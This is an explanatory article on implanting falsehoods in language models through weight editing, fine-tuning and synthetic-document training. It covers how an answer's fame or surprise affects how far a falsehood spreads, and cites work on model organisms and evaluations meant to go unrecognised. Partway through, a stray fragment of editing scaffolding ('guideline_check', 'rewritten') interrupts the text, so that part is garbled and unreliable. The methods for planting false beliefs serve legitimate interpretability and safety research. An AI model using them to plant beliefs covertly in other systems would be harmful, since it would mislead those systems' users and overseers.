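# How the prior strength of an answer affects the spread of falsehoods implanted in language models

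## What are a salient answer, an implanted falsehood and its spread?

A language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and picking one according to those probabilities. Researchers can change a model so that it answers a particular question falsely, for instance that the capital of France is Lyon, and this often changes its answers to other questions too. How far the falsehood spreads could depend on whether the false answer is a famous name or an obscure one, and whether it is a plausible or absurd answer to the question. But researchers use "salient" and "spread" each in several senses, and a result about one sense may not hold for another.

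People implant falsehoods for practical reasons. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) mention safety evaluations that work only if the model does not recognize them as evaluations, and "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can test detection methods on them. Some of the same techniques are also used to replace outdated facts with current ones. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) gives the example of changing the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Keir Starmer. Researchers in this area often say that a model "believes" something. Here, as in Sutradhar and Roger's paper, this means only that the model behaves as if it held the belief.

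### Answers as probabilities

A model gets its probabilities from pretraining. Its numerical settings, called weights, start at arbitrary values. A training program runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on a much smaller, chosen set of texts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which the GPT models reliably continue with "Seattle". When a name has several tokens, its probability is the chance of the first token times the chance of the second given the first, and so on.

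Most papers break a fact into a subject, a relation and an answer, which they usually call the "object". Alexander Fleming discovered lysozyme, an enzyme in tears and egg white, in the early 1920s. Suppose researchers change a model so that it names the singer Taylor Swift as the discoverer instead. Lysozyme is the subject, "discoverer" is the relation, Swift is the target answer and Fleming is the displaced answer.

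Some implanted falsehoods do not replace an existing answer. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes modifying a fact that the model already encodes from injecting one that it lacks. Whether a change is a modification or an injection therefore depends on the model as well as the fact. The Swift falsehood would be an injection for a small model with no stored answer for lysozyme.

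### Three ways to implant a falsehood

Knowledge editing changes one stored fact in a model. Its best-known form, weight editing, calculates the change to the weights directly. Meng and colleagues treat one weight matrix W, in a middle layer of the network, as a lookup table. When the model processes the last token of a subject's name, that layer produces a list of numbers, called the key, that identifies the subject. Multiplying W by the key gives a second list, called the value, which later layers use to produce the answer.

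To move the Space Needle to Paris, Meng and colleagues first compute its key, averaging over 50 short random openings placed before the name so that the key does not depend on one context. They then search for a value v\* that makes the model continue with "Paris" while leaving its account of what kind of thing the Space Needle is almost unchanged. The last step is algebra. Writing k\* for the key, and K and V for the keys and values already in the table, they solve for a new matrix Ŵ:

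minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

The new pair must hold exactly, and the old pairs should change as little as possible. The solution is W plus one simple correction matrix. Researchers call this family of methods "locate-then-edit", and *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes it as a mainstream approach to knowledge editing. According to *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), researchers usually want an edit to change only the targeted fact, alter few parameters, hold when the fact is rephrased, and preserve the model's general quality.

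`-external notes, not the paragraph.
- The last sentence adds a contrasting example, so it stays.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
In the lookup-table picture, a change can leak when two subjects have similar keys, because a correction made for one also alters the output for the other. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, measure this similarity, the key overlap, as the inner product of the two keys. If the keys of lysozyme and pepsin point in nearly the same direction, their overlap is high. An enzyme and a football club would presumably have less overlap.

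To implant a falsehood by fine-tuning, researchers write it out in short statements and train the model on them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, generate 150 question-and-answer pairs for each changed fact, and mix in 400 neutral factual pairs and 100 from outside the domain to keep the model from fitting the falsehood at the expense of everything else. They train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones frozen. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, use only one short passage, which replaces one of the eight texts in a training batch for 20 to 40 consecutive batches.

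Synthetic document fine-tuning works on a different scale. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes how a language model writes documents that reinforce the false claim, and researchers then train the target model on them as if they were more pretraining text. The usual training set in that paper is 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens for one falsehood.

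*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model uses this description to generate types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), then ideas for each type, then full texts, which it criticises and revises once. The training data combines these texts with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For the claim about Swift and lysozyme, the generated texts might include an obituary of her laboratory supervisor, a chapter on tears and a newspaper profile headlined "From enzymes to stadiums".

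These methods can implant different kinds of falsehood. A weight edit needs a short subject and a short answer, whereas a set of documents can tell a story with reasons and supporting detail. This difference affects measurement, because it is easy to calculate how improbable "Swift" was as the next word of one training sentence, but much harder to give a single such number for 40,000 documents. A falsehood can also be put in the prompt, but that leaves the weights unchanged and lasts only for the conversation.

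### Four things "salience" can mean

**The fame of the target answer** is how often that entity appears in the training text. Researchers can seldom count this directly, so they use substitute measures, mostly from Wikipedia. Swift is famous by any of them. Zhang and colleagues count how many facts in a large graph point to an entity, then check that count against how often the name occurs in English Wikipedia and how many people view its page.

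**The surprise of the target answer.** Surprise is how improbable the model finds that answer in its particular sentence, before any training on it. Sun and colleagues measure it by taking a passage up to its key word and reading off the probability that the model gives to that word. Fame belongs to a name wherever it occurs, while surprise belongs to a name in a place, so the two can come apart completely. The probabilities in this table are made up, but their order is what one would expect after the words "The discoverer of lysozyme was":

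| Target answer | Fame | Probability before training (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Louis Pasteur | high | 1 in 50 |
| Taylor Swift | high | 1 in 10 million |
| Vincent Allison, who worked on lysozyme with Fleming | low | 1 in 100 |
| A goalkeeper in a village league | low | 1 in a billion |

Swift is a very famous name but a very surprising answer, while Allison is a fairly expected answer here even though hardly anyone has heard of him. Comparing only Pasteur with the goalkeeper would not show whether fame or surprise had made the difference.

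**The fame of the subject.** Penicillin is far better known than lysozyme, so a falsehood about who discovered penicillin concerns a subject the model has seen much more text about, whichever false discoverer is named. Cohen and colleagues use this sense when they select popular subjects, defined as those whose Wikipedia page was among the thousand most viewed in at least one month between 2020 and 2022.

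**The fame of the displaced answer** is how well known the correct answer is. Alexander Fleming discovered both penicillin and lysozyme, so a falsehood about who discovered either one displaces a famous man. Diastase, another enzyme, is perhaps as little known as lysozyme, but its discoverer was the French chemist Anselme Payen, so putting Swift in his place displaces someone obscure. When Zhang and colleagues write about updating "popular" facts, they mean facts whose original, correct answer is popular.

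Plausibility, which is easy to confuse with surprise, is how well a whole claim fits with what the model already treats as true. Slocum and colleagues sort their false claims into four grades. Some describe events after the model's training data ends, so nothing in the data contradicts them. Others describe recent events within the period the data covers, and are false but conceivable. "Subtle" claims are technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air. "Egregious" claims contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They also try two numerical measures. In one, they ask the unmodified model to rate each claim from 1 to 10. In the other, they compare the probabilities it gives to the true and false options in multiple-choice questions.

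A claim's plausibility can differ from how surprising its words are, depending on the wording. After "The discoverer of lysozyme was the American pop singer Taylor", the token "Swift" has a probability close to 1, so its surprise is tiny, though the claim is still absurd. The claim "The technician who washed Fleming's glassware was Edith Marlow" is plausible, but the name is invented, so no model would have given it much probability.

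### Four things "spread" can mean

Suppose the implant has worked and the model now names Swift as the discoverer of lysozyme. Different follow-up questions look for different effects.

If a model is taught that Swift, not Fleming, discovered lysozyme, its answer to "What nationality was the discoverer of lysozyme?" ought to change from Scottish to American. This is a warranted consequence, meaning another fact that would have to change if the implanted statement were true. Cohen and colleagues call the full set of these changes the "ripple effect" of an edit, and its size the edit's "severity". Their tests stay within two steps of the edited fact. Some ask about facts that follow by logic (if A is B's sibling, B is A's), some combine the new answer with other facts about it, as the nationality question does, and some ask about the subject under another name. They also check that facts that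 should stay the same do so.

The consequences of an implanted falsehood are not always clear. Swift was born in 1989, so either the date of the discovery must change by several decades or something stranger must be true. Slocum and colleagues write out a whole background world partly to settle such questions in advance.

*Who discovered pepsin?* The answer is Theodor Schwann, and nothing about lysozyme bears on it. If the model says Swift, that is intrusion, the target answer turning up where it does not follow. Sun and colleagues call it "priming", a word from experimental psychology. In one of their passages the colour vermilion is associated with joy, and after training on it they test openings such as "The color of the sand typically is". Their score is a ratio, averaged over the test openings:

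priming score = average of (probability of the target answer after training ÷ probability before)

Because this measure is a ratio, a word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100, even though almost no user would see it.

A collateral error is a wrong answer to a question that the model used to get right and whose true answer has not changed. For example, a model makes a collateral error if it answered "Fleming" before the update when asked who discovered penicillin, and answers "Howard Florey" afterwards. Kaplan and colleagues call such errors hallucinations, a narrower use of the word than the everyday one. Zhang and colleagues' flip rate is the share of questions answered correctly before the update that the model gets wrong afterwards. If the model answered 24 test questions correctly before the update and gets 6 of those wrong afterwards, the flip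 rate is 25%.

If the model had answered "Swift" to the penicillin question, that would have been both a collateral error and an intrusion. Intrusion can also occur without a collateral error, when the target answer becomes more probable but stays less probable than the right one, or when the question has no single right answer. A test that counts every changed answer near the edit as damage will wrongly include warranted consequences, which are changes that the new statement requires.

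A model makes an unprompted mention of a topic when it brings the topic up in reply to a question that doesn't ask about it, such as mentioning lysozyme when asked what a student should consider before choosing a career in medicine. Slocum and colleagues test for this with questions at several distances from the implanted claim. They count any mention of the topic, whether or not the model repeats the falsehood, so a reply that brought up lysozyme and credited Fleming would count. They call this tendency "salience". Salience in their sense is a result of training, whereas the four meanings set out above all describe the entities and the sentence before training.

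The four kinds of spread may not rise and fall together. A model that had only learned to say "Swift" after the word "discoverer" would show a lot of intrusion but might still call the discoverer of lysozyme a Scot. A model that had learned the claim as a piece of history might change the discoverer's nationality but not its answer about pepsin.

The question "do salient falsehoods spread further?" is too loose to answer without specifying the kind of salience and the kind of spread. Testing it requires measuring one kind of salience for many falsehoods before implanting them and one kind of spread afterward, then checking whether that salience predicts the spread when the other kinds of salience stay fixed. Keeping them fixed is hard. Replacing Swift with Allison makes the target answer both less famous and less surprising, and moving from lysozyme to diastase changes the subject as well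 as the displaced answer.

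## How does the frequency of a name in training text bias a model's answers?

Even before anyone implants a falsehood in a language model, it answers questions about well-known people and places more accurately, and its mistakes often lean towards a familiar name. Both tendencies matter because an implanted answer has to compete with whatever the model would otherwise have said. Most of the evidence suggests that how often a name appears in texts about the subject of the question matters more than how often it appears overall.

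### Rare facts and the long tail

Most entities appear rarely in training text, and researchers call these entities the long tail. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a fact appeared in the pretraining text by counting the documents that mention both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The paper compared these counts with accuracy on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The count is a rough measure, because only a third of the 300 documents the researchers sampled and read held enough information to answer the question.

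Obscure questions might be harder, which would produce the same pattern even if frequency had no effect. Kandpal and colleagues checked this in two ways. Human annotators who were given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the models. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights, then picked 100 questions from each band of document counts and deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of the training text. They trained a new model on the rest. Its accuracy was much lower on questions that had had many relevant documents, but only a little lower on those that had had few, which the original model already answered poorly. Some of the drop may have come from the new model training for 30% fewer steps.

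*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) measured a subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views rather than by counting documents. Its test set, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions covering 16 relations, such as a book's author or a person's occupation. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but its davinci-003 version answered only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects correctly. Two much smaller models, with 6 and 20 billion weights, scored 15% and 16% on those 4,000 questions. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects.

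Some relations did not follow the trend. Models could often guess a country from the look of a name, so accuracy on those questions was high even for unpopular subjects. Where a relation has few possible answers, models often gave the most common one, such as "red" for a colour. The subject's page views do not measure this bias towards frequent answers.

Some measures of frequency predict accuracy better than others. Gottesman, Gilae-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, found that the number of text passages containing both subject and answer tracked accuracy better than the subject's page views. Kandpal and colleagues had earlier found that when subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the frequency of either one alone no longer predicted accuracy. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy in Pythia-12B, a model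 with public training data, rose with both the frequency of the particular name in the question and the entity's total frequency under all its names, though the total was the better predictor.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put frequency and model size into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked automatically whether the references were real. For 16 of the models, with between 1 and 405 billion weights, they fitted

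quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of weights, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Because of the logarithms, going from 100 works to 1,000 adds as much inside the brackets as going from 1,000 to 10,000, and a larger model can make up for a rarer topic. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality across the 16 models, and for 74–94% within a single family of models.

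Smith and colleagues suggest that a network stores more facts than it has separate directions for, so the facts overlap and interfere. A frequent fact leaves a stronger signal, and a larger network has less interference. They present this as an account that fits the data, though others might fit too. A topic with a large literature also has more distinct facts to learn, so S measures more than repetition.

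Results from the strongest models differ somewhat from earlier ones. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished facts that a model has not stored from facts that it has stored but cannot recall. Using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they tested storage by giving the model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asking it to continue the passage or answer a question about the missing fact. They tested recall by asking ordinary questions without the passage, in several wordings and in both directions.

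GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without intermediate reasoning. Popularity mostly affected recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Among the stored facts, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Letting the model reason before answering narrowed that gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

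This makes it harder to distinguish changing a fact that a model already holds from adding one that it lacks. A model that cannot name the discoverer of lysozyme may still have the answer, Fleming, stored. In that case, an experimenter who thinks they are filling a gap is overwriting an existing answer. However, all the facts came from Wikipedia, and the figures for more obscure material could be much worse.

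### The answer that keeps the subject company

*Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) describes one source of wrong answers, a "co-occurrence bias" in which a model prefers a word that often appears in the same documents as the subject over the correct answer. In a hypothetical example, a model names Toronto as the capital of Canada because its training text mentions Canada with Toronto more often than with Ottawa.

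They found examples of this bias in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. It answered that Google owned Bell Labs, but the test set's answer was Nokia. Bell Labs appeared with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744. The model also answered that Yutaka Abe, a Japanese film director, died in Tokyo, but he died in Kyoto. His name appeared with Tokyo in 43 documents and with Kyoto in 14.

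This bias usually helps. Kang and Choi built a baseline that ignores the question's meaning and picks whichever candidate appears in the most documents with the subject. When they limited the candidates to words that answer questions of that kind, the baseline got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J did.

In 38% of GPT-J's mistakes, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the correct answer did. The figure was 95% for facts whose correct answer almost never appeared with the subject. Part of that rise is expected, because a wrong answer can easily outnumber a correct one that hardly ever appears. But GPT-J also tended to answer with words that often appear with the subject. Even for these rarest facts, its answers had an average conditional probability of 0.26 given the subject (roughly, the share of the subject's documents that contain the answer), compared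 with 0.01 for the correct answers.

Fine-tuning did not remove the bias. Kang and Choi trained the models on 70% of the facts and tested them on the rest. Overall accuracy rose, but the models still did worse on rare pairings, including pairings they had just seen in fine-tuning. Removing the half of the training facts with the strongest pairings helped GPT-J memorise the rare ones that remained and made it worse on the frequent ones. The removal made almost no difference to accuracy on facts outside the training set.

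These facts were true, but the bias may work the same way for false ones. If it does, it would be easier to install Louis Pasteur than Taylor Swift as the discoverer of lysozyme by brief fine-tuning, even though Swift is more famous. Pasteur probably appears in many histories of bacteriology that also mention lysozyme, whereas hardly any document mentions it together with Swift. Co-occurrence is therefore closer to surprise than to fame, but it is cruder because a count of shared documents doesn't measure how the two terms are related. For example, hundreds of articles about ice hockey may mention both Toronto and Canada without discussing which city is the capital.

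A common fact can also displace a rarer one that has similar wording. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) considers two groups of statements that share some words, with one group much more common in the training text. Suppose many sentences name Fleming as the discoverer of penicillin and only a few name Schwann as the discoverer of pepsin. Both groups contain the words "the discoverer of", so if the model gives too little weight to the name of the substance, it answers "Fleming" when asked about pepsin. This looks exactly like intrusion, although nobody has implanted anything, so anyone who measures intrusion after training needs to know how probable the answer was beforehand.

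### A false capital in the prompt

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, studied how models respond to prompts that directly contradict something they have learned. Each prompt stated a false capital, for example that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital of that country. They paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of the others, which gave 62,992 prompts. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights, and counted how often each country and city appears in Pythia's training text.

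The more often a country's name appeared in training text, the more often the model ignored the prompt and gave the true capital. This fits the results on accuracy, since the capital of a famous country also appears many times in that text. Models repeated a frequent false city less often than a rare one, regardless of how frequent the country was. They tended to give the true answer when the prompt named Beijing as the capital, but more often answered "Palikir" when it named Palikir, the capital of Micronesia.

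If the model simply favoured famous names, a famous false city would be harder to resist, but it was easier. Yu and colleagues did not test why. One possibility is that the model associates Beijing so strongly with China that the claim that it is the capital of Poland conflicts with two well-learned facts instead of one. Every false answer in the experiment was the capital of another country, so the design cannot separate the effect of a city's fame from that of its link to its own country.

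The researchers also traced part of the mechanism to a single attention head, a small component that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, this head pushed the model towards the memorised capital. When they reversed and reduced the head's output, the model repeated the false city in 88% of prompts and gave the true one in 4%.

The effect of the country's frequency has only partly held up. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on 31 models and found a clear effect in 17. The effect disappeared in the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen3, a family reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. Fouilhé and colleagues could not tell which of two possible explanations was right. Training on so much text may teach a model even the capitals of obscure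 countries so firmly that frequency stops mattering, or the general word-frequency list they used may be a poor match for Qwen3's private training data.

In some models, the wording of the prompt mattered more than the frequency of the name. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, replacing a plain question-and-answer prompt with a sentence beginning "Of course" changed the rate of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. An effect of frequency found with one template may therefore not appear with another.

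All these experiments involve prompting rather than training, so the resistance to famous false answers may not extend to a model fine-tuned on the claim that Poland's capital is Beijing.

### Do models choose a name because it is famous?

Early in training, models favor the name that appears more often in the training text, at least when comparing two things. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models at many points during pretraining which of two countries is larger, along with similar questions about films, universities and people. France appears about three times as often as Brazil in the text they used, though Brazil is far larger. At each point, they worked out whether a model's choices followed the frequency of the names, their order in the question or the true sizes. Models first chose the more frequent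 name, then tended to choose whichever name was in a certain position, and finally chose correctly, if they learned the task at all.

Chan and colleagues showed that the training text caused the first phase. They trained small models on text selected so that every country appeared about equally often, and the preference for frequent names became much weaker. Selecting text this way also changes its topics, which could account for some of the difference. The same early preference appeared in OLMo-2, a family of models with up to 32 billion weights, trained on ordinary text. After 9 billion tokens of training, frequency was the best predictor of the largest model's choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong.

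The preference faded with further training but never quite disappeared in the small models, which remained more accurate when the correct answer was the more frequent name. Popularity is often a useful clue in such comparisons. In most of the datasets in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the more popular item is also the larger one well over half the time. Atoms are an exception, at 24%, because familiar elements such as hydrogen and carbon are light.

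There is also evidence that fully trained models favor famous names. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tests 22 models on four sets of multiple-choice questions and measures popularity by Wikipedia page views. Replacing the wrong options with more or less popular ones, while keeping the questions the same, greatly changed the models' accuracy. In one example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct answer, the less famous Marie de' Medici.

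*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied more recent models and points the other way. Its test, Scientist QA, is based on the Wikipedia profiles of 9,090 scientists. Hu, Tong and colleagues paired scientists with very similar profiles and had a language model write a description that fits both, followed by one fact that rules out one of them. For example, both Albert Einstein and Edward Witten are theoretical physicists who gave the Gibbs Lectures and became Foreign Members of the Royal Society. The description of them ends by stating that this person never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the answer is Witten.

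Hu and colleagues put 2,925 such questions to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, each at two levels of reasoning. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the prompt gave only the two names. For each item, the models also answered two separate questions about the deciding fact, such as whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Many errors occurred on items where the model answered these questions correctly. Claude, at its lower reasoning level, answered both separate questions correctly for 76% of the items and still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those.

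The researchers scored each scientist's fame by the length of their Wikipedia page, its views and its number of external links, to test whether fame explained the errors. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.30% of all questions. If fame made models more likely to choose a name, that share should have been higher among their errors. It was lower in all eight settings, between 44.64% and 57.12%. Claude at its lower reasoning level was wrong on 34% of the questions where the wrong candidate was not the more famous one, and on 17% of those where it was.

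Fame could have two opposite effects here. It might bias a model towards Einstein, but it might also make the model more likely to recall that Einstein won the prize, which rules him out. Hu and colleagues have some evidence on this from cases where a model got exactly one of the two separate questions right. In those cases, the model's knowledge of the deciding fact could not settle the choice, so a bias towards famous names should have been visible. Yet models picked the more famous scientist only 45–50% of the time. That is roughly the rate expected if fame made no difference, given that models still answered most of these questions correctly and the correct scientist was usually the less famous one.

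Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from associations tied to a relation, such as the link between a scientist and a particular award, university or post. A description that mentions a prize may call up the person most strongly linked with that prize, even when the description includes the word "never". The models got the same ten questions wrong in all eight settings, and all ten depended on education, honours or professional roles. In one of them, every model chose Frances Arnold over Jennifer Doudna, although Doudna is at least as well known. The evidence for relation-specific associations is indirect. The test is evidence against a general preference for famous people, but the companies' training text is private, so the researchers could not count how often each scientist appears with each award.

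The multiple-choice results may conflict with Hu and colleagues' account less than they seem to. Marguerite of Valois is a more famous name than Marie de' Medici, but she also has strong links to the same king and court, since both women were married to Henry IV of France. Replacing an obscure wrong option with a popular one could easily strengthen such links as well as increase fame. Scientist QA controls for this better because it pairs people with nearly matching profiles, but its questions are unusual in that the deciding fact is often something a person did not do. A direct test would ask a model that does not know who discovered lysozyme to choose between Swift and a moderately well-known bacteriologist. The model would choose Swift if general fame decided the answer, but Hu and colleagues' account predicts the bacteriologist, which seems much more likely.

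## Does a surprising answer turn up in more unrelated questions than an expected one?

In the models tested so far, the lower the probability a model gave a word in a text before training on it, the more often that word tends to turn up afterwards in answers to unrelated questions. Most of the evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who trained models on one short text at a time and compared many texts that share the same keyword. A keyword is equally famous in all of its texts, so fame cannot explain why it turned up in more unrelated answers after training on some texts than on others.

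### Twelve words in 1,320 texts

The experiment used three keywords from each of four themes:

| Theme | Keywords |
|---|---|
| Colours | mauve, vermilion, purple |
| Places | Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada |
| Jobs | nutritionist, electrician, teacher |
| Foods | ramen, haggis, spaghetti |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, wrote 110 texts for each keyword, ten of each of 11 kinds. The keyword normally appears only in the last sentence. The kinds run roughly from ordinary to bizarre. The most ordinary are true facts, in a long and a short version, such as the fact that most American states require teachers to have a bachelor's degree. They are followed by dull stories, rambling stories, stories with many characters, encyclopedia entries about invented discoveries, and tall tales from a friend. Fantasies, odd claims about a faraway land, and outright falsehoods are stranger still. One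 falsehood describes a compass as a device for taking the temperature of geysers, with a needle that points toward the nearest haggis. The most bizarre texts are the fantasies with their words in random order.

Only some of these texts state falsehoods. An ordinary story that mentions an artist from Tajikistan contradicts nothing the model has learned, and a true sentence can contain a surprising word. The experiment therefore tests the effect of surprise rather than falsity, so its results should apply to correcting a model as well as to implanting falsehoods in it.

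Sun and colleagues trained a model on each text separately, so every combination of model and training task took 1,320 runs. Each text appeared in 20 consecutive batches when the accompanying texts were instructions with suitable responses, and in 40 when they came from Wikipedia. The models were two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma, the 7-billion-weight version of Llama, and FLAN, a relative of PaLM 2 that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

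### From joy to polluted water

One of the vermilion texts begins with invented facts about hurricanes and ends with the claim that people most often associate joy with vermilion, an orange-red. After training on it, the model also gave "vermilion" as the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water. When prompted to continue a sentence about polluted water, it wrote that the colour is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". Some of these answers replaced ones to which the model had given a fairly high probability, such as grey for sand.

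The priming score, or intrusion score, is the average factor by which the keyword's probability grows in test openings such as the one about sand. Sun and colleagues apply the same ratio to the training text itself to measure memorisation. With w for the keyword and C for the training text up to the keyword, the memorisation score is

S_mem = P_after(w | C) ÷ P_before(w | C)

where P_before and P_after are the model's probabilities before and after training. A score of 1 means no change. Suppose that "vermilion" goes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 in the opening about sand, and from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 in the one about water. The two ratios are 100 and 10, so the intrusion score is 55. If the word goes from 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 10 at the end of its own training text, the memorisation score is 9,000.

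### How well surprise predicted intrusion

Before training, Sun and colleagues took eight simple measurements of each text, including its length, how easy it was to read, how poorly the model predicted the whole text, and how uncertain the model's next-word prediction was at the keyword. They then correlated each measurement with the logarithm of the intrusion score. The keyword's probability had the strongest correlation on average. The lower it was before training, the more the keyword intruded afterwards. A correlation based only on the rank order of the texts gave much the same result.

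There also seemed to be a threshold at a keyword probability of about 1 in 1,000. Texts with less probable keywords caused intrusion, and texts with more probable ones caused very little. Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern across keywords, in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, and with both kinds of accompanying training text.

The experiment did not include people's names, but the threshold gives a clear prediction for the lysozyme example. With the invented probabilities given earlier, Louis Pasteur (1 in 50) and Vincent Allison (1 in 100) should hardly turn up in answers to a question about pepsin, while Taylor Swift (1 in 10 million) and the village goalkeeper (1 in a billion) should both turn up. On this account, Swift's fame makes no difference, because her name and the goalkeeper's are both unlikely to follow "The discoverer of lysozyme was".

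When Sun and colleagues included the text in only one of every 20 batches, the link between surprise and intrusion was already clear after the model had trained on it three times. The link held at frequencies from every batch to one batch in 50. When they trained on two texts from different themes at once, each caused as much intrusion as it did alone.

Much research on knowledge editing would probably miss most of this variation. The standard test set, Meng and colleagues' CounterFact, consists of short false statements, each made up of a subject, a relation and an answer. Sun and colleagues applied their procedure to 100 of these statements, about places and jobs, and found that intrusion varied over a narrower range than with their own texts.

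Comparing texts that share a keyword holds the keyword's fame fixed, but other things still vary. A text that ends with an improbable "haggis" usually also makes an absurd claim, has a fantastical style and contains other improbable words. The correlation alone can't show which of these matters. However, the keyword's own probability predicted intrusion better than the model's overall difficulty with the text did, which is some evidence that the keyword's probability matters.

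### Mostly questions of the same kind

The questions in these tests share a theme with the training text, but their answers don't follow from it. For example, after a text that links joy with vermilion, the questions are about the colours of other things. When Sun and colleagues asked questions from a different theme, such as jobs or countries after a text about a colour, the keyword still turned up, but much less.

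Some of that drop is expected because "vermilion" isn't a country and hardly fits after "The country is". But a similar pattern appears in research on collateral errors, where grammar matters less. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on unknown facts of one type produced errors mainly on facts of the same type, with some spillover to others. These errors developed much faster when the training data held only unknown facts of that type than when it also included some known ones. Perhaps the known facts reinforce the usual answers. Training on a single text about vermilion provides no such reinforcement, unless the accompanying text happens to mention other colours.

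### What a ratio can hide

Because the intrusion score is a ratio, a change that almost no user would see can score higher than one that many users would see. A word that rises from 0.001% to 0.1% scores 100, while a word that rises from 5% to 45% scores only 9. In a thousand answers, though, the first change adds about one appearance of the word and the second adds 400.

This matters less than it might seem for the main result, because all 110 texts for a keyword share the same test openings and start from the same model, so P_before is the same for all of them. If one vermilion text scores higher than another, "vermilion" must have ended up more probable in at least some of the openings. The score still gives the most weight to the openings where the word was least likely at first. In the invented example above, the sentence about sand adds ten times as much to the score as the sentence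 about water, although "vermilion" ends up ten times more probable in the sentence about water.

Sun and colleagues also checked what PaLM 2 would write. They had it produce ten tokens after each test opening, drawing each token at random according to its probability, and counted how often the keyword appeared. The keyword appeared more often when the intrusion score was higher, so the effect shows up in written answers and not only in tiny probabilities. To save computing time, they checked only four of the 12 keywords: vermilion, electrician, Tajikistan and haggis.

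Scores for different keywords are harder to compare, because the keywords start at different probabilities. If "purple" starts at 1% in some opening, its ratio there can be at most 100, whereas if "mauve" starts at 0.01% in the same opening, its ratio can reach 10,000. A rare word can therefore outscore a common one even if both end up equally probable. Using the scores for mauve and purple, or for Tajikistan and Canada, as a test of fame would partly or wholly measure this effect. The sampling check avoids the problem, but it didn't include purple or Canada.

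The experiment was not designed to test the effect of a keyword's fame. Sun and colleagues picked the three keywords in each theme arbitrarily, and the texts for each keyword must also include its own pair of companion nouns, such as "hurricane" and "lullaby" for vermilion and "candle" and "harp" for Canada. A difference between two keywords could therefore come from their companions. The link between surprise and intrusion is not confined to obscure words, though, since the common words purple, Canada, teacher and spaghetti also intruded more when they were surprising.

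A fair test of fame's effect would choose many common and many rare words, put them in sentences where the model assigns them equally low probability, and count how often each word appears in written answers. For lysozyme, that would mean finding an obscure person whose name the model assigns the same probability as Swift's.

### Rewriting the lead-up to the word

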